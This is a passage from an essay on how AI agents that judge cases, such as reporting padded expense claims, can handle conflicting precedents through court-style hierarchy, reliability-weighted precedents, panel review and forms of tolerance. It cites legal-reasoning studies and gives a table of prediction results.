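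Di Florio and colleagues prove that this procedure always gives a single answer if at least one binding precedent remains and no two decisions count as simultaneous. But they allow decisions from the same day or week to count as simultaneous, because neither court could have read the other's reasons. Two such decisions from the same court can leave a conflict unresolved.

The answer also depends on putting a court's rank before a ruling's date. *XAI-LAW* (2026), which describes a program for modelling legal decisions, reports two contradictory rulings on whether neck pain counts as a personal injury. The more recent ruling held that it does not, and the ruling with higher authority held that it does. The program had no rule for whether recency or authority takes priority, so it reported a contradiction. Di Florio and colleagues' procedure would have followed the higher court.

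Some systems deliberately leave such conflicts to people. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) describes a tool for Indian law that warns users when the precedents behind an answer conflict, marks its confidence as low and refers them to any ruling by a larger bench. The paper argues that someone without a lawyer is better served by honest uncertainty than by a confident answer based on one side of the conflict. A tool that only gives advice can stop there, but an accounting agent still has to send the message or leave it unsent.

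Companies could copy parts of this structure, for instance by letting a review panel overrule individual annotators and treating a ruling as unreliable if its author never saw the relevant policy. But the panel's rank would give it the final say without making its rulings correct. Preferring the latest ruling makes sense for courts because, as Di Florio and colleagues point out, political, economic or social changes may affect how a court sees a precedent. That reason doesn't apply to annotators who rule only days apart.

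### Weighing precedents by their track record

Without a hierarchy, a system could give more weight to precedents that have proved reliable. In *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray (2025) developed a way to do this using only the outcomes and factors of past cases. As in the result model, a precedent applies to any case that is at least as strong for the side that won the precedent. The method counts how often that side won or lost when the precedent applied. A precedent that other courts agreed with nine times out of ten has an estimated reliability of 90%, with more uncertainty if it applied to few cases.

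For a new case, the method finds the precedents that apply, drops redundant ones and combines the rest. If approvals and condemnations are equally common overall, the odds of approval are

odds = ∏ᵢ [θᵢ / (1 − θᵢ)] × ∏ⱼ [(1 − θⱼ) / θⱼ],

where θᵢ is the reliability of each precedent for approval and θⱼ that of each precedent for condemnation. Suppose two precedents with 60% reliability favour approval and one with 90% reliability favours condemnation. The odds are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1/9 = 0.25, so the probability of approval is 20%. A simple vote would have favoured approval by two to one. The full method also allows for uncertainty about each reliability and for unequal numbers of approvals and condemnations.

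Morello and colleagues tested it on 201 US court decisions about whether police had reasonable grounds to prolong a traffic stop because they suspected drugs. The courts found grounds in about 62% of cases. In each of 30 trials, the methods learned from 80% of the decisions and predicted the rest. The table gives the average F1 score, with both outcomes counting equally. For the last column, the researchers filled in the more common outcome wherever a method gave no answer.

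| Method | Cases answered | F1, answered cases | F1, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only if all applicable precedents agree | 69% | 0.841 | 0.733 |
| Count precedents | 83% | 0.786 | 0.751 |
| Random votes weighted by reliability | 86% | 0.780 | 0.750 |
| Combine reliabilities as odds | 86% | 0.783 | 0.754 |
| Random forest, a standard machine-learning method | 100% | 0.740 | 0.740 |

Learning the reliabilities barely improved on counting. The new method's advantages are mostly practical. It cited an average of 2.47 precedents per decision, compared with 6.14 for the random votes, so people can check its reasoning more easily. Its accuracy also generally rose when it declined to answer the cases it was least sure of, and a system could pass those cases to a person.

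The method measures reliability by agreement with other rulings, so it would give low scores to rulings from a lone judge who was right or from a careful minority with different values. It predicts what a typical judge would say. A company can use that to anticipate complaints, but not to determine whether the dissenters are wrong.

Some of the conflicts in the traffic-stop data could have been resolved better by describing the evidence more precisely. One factor was that the contents of the vehicle suggested drugs. This tended to mean strong evidence, such as a powerful smell of marijuana, where the courts had sided with the police, and weaker evidence, such as syringes, where they hadn't. Morello and Ciabattoni, in *A Bayesian View of the Result Model*, think dividing the factor in two would probably remove these inconsistencies. They also name differences in judges' priorities and genuinely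 borderline cases as sources of conflict. Weighting the precedents treats all of these as uncertainty about the outcome.

### Who may correct a ruling?

An AI that suspects a ruling is an error should be able to flag it and rely on it less, but not delete it. The strongest reason to correct a ruling is that the judge who made it has withdrawn it. If the judge can't be reached or refuses to withdraw it, a company can give a panel the power to overrule it, as a higher court can. The record should show whether the judge withdrew the ruling or the panel overruled it.

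Keeping the old ruling on file also lets the company restore it. In a later version of Di Florio and colleagues' model, if a court overrules a precedent while ignoring a higher authority, the overruling doesn't count and the precedent regains its force. Similarly, a panel might override a judge's condemnation of an agent's message because the log shows only the manager's address, then learn that the address forwarded everything to the whole department. If the company had deleted the condemnation, the panel would have to work out for itself what the judge had noticed. The company should also recheck any later rulings that relied on the panel's override.

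### Recording a distinction so that someone can reopen it

When an AI records a distinction between cases, it should note which fact separates them, which outcome that fact favours, which rulings it reconciles and what evidence there is that it mattered to the judges. In the invented example, the AI records the duty to report before anyone has tested it, so it should mark the distinction as provisional. Otherwise, a guess that was reasonable at a 20% probability could later look like an established rule.

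The AI should reconsider the distinction if judges start condemning reports at firms that have a written duty, because the distinction would no longer predict their rulings. It should also do so if the judge who made the original condemnation withdraws it, because the distinction would have nothing left to explain. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) describes a program that registers contradictory results so that an expert can resolve them and update its rules. The program's designers expect most contradictions to come from wrongly encoded rules or missing exceptions, rather than from the law itself. This is a good reason to revisit the list of factors whenever a new conflict appears, before treating it as a dispute about values.

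### What can tolerance mean for a system that must act?

Someone judging the agent can accept both rulings, but the agent must either send the message or not. Tolerance can guide that choice in at least three ways.

| Form of tolerance | What the agent does about a padded claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted range | Reports or stays silent, depending on other considerations | Similar employees may be treated differently for no reason they can see |
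| Local choice | Follows the policy that each firm has chosen | The people affected may have had no say in the policy |
| Fixed convention | Does the same everywhere, under a published rule | Everyone must live with one side's answer |

A permitted range works best when the agent has a sensible way to choose within it, rather than choosing at random or following whichever past ruling the software retrieves. The agent might prefer the action that is easier to undo, such as asking the employee about the receipt before telling the manager.

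Letting each group choose its own rule suits cases where people disagree more between groups than within them. One firm can tell its agents to report every discrepancy, and another can tell them to leave small ones to colleagues. But a firm's managers may choose strict reporting for junior staff and discretion for themselves, so a company that offers firms this choice still has to limit it.

A convention may be necessary when agents from different firms work together, or when the AI cannot find out what a firm prefers. The case base should keep the dissenting rulings as reasonable views and record the convention as a choice, so that nobody later cites the convention as proof that the dissenters were wrong.

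### Does tolerance treat like cases differently?

One objection to tolerating conflicting rulings is that it is unfair. Suppose two employees each pad a hotel bill by $180, and an agent reports only one of them. If their cases differ only in which ruling the agent followed, the reported employee has a legitimate complaint, even if both outcomes were permissible. Asylum seekers in New York had a much more serious version of this complaint, since their chances depended heavily on which judge they got.

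Making the agent treat everyone alike would remove this complaint, but the agent might then treat everyone badly. If the uniform rule rests on a misreading, the mistake affects every employee and may be harder to discover, because no contrary decisions remain for comparison. If the rule reflects the values of whoever had the power to choose it, people with other reasonable values lose everywhere instead of only in some places. This matters more for an AI than for a single court judge, because thousands of firms may use the same model.

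A single principle can produce consistent but terrible decisions. Caputo recounts Sunstein's criticism of the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Buck v. Bell*, in which Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld a forced sterilisation law. Holmes drew analogies to other cases, but Sunstein argues that he was really applying a very general principle of public welfare, which he hadn't tested against narrower principles that might have explained those cases equally well. Conflicting rulings can prompt such a test, so a company that removes the conflict too early loses a reason to run one.

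However, this argument supports keeping dissenting rulings on file and reviewing the rule. It doesn't justify treating two colleagues differently at random. A company can tolerate disagreement between judges while requiring its agents to act consistently within each firm. Employees of different firms would still face different rules, but they already do for travel allowances and working hours, for example. The difference is easier to defend if each firm has chosen its rule openly and employees can find out what it is and challenge it.

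Predictability also has value where no single answer is right. A country can have its drivers keep to the left or the right, as long as they know which. Employees who know that the agent reports every discrepancy can check their claims before submitting them, and those who know that it asks them before reporting one needn't fear that a typing error will reach the manager. Employees can't plan around an agent that decides afresh each time. For the same reason, a company that changes its convention should announce the change in advance and apply it only to later claims.
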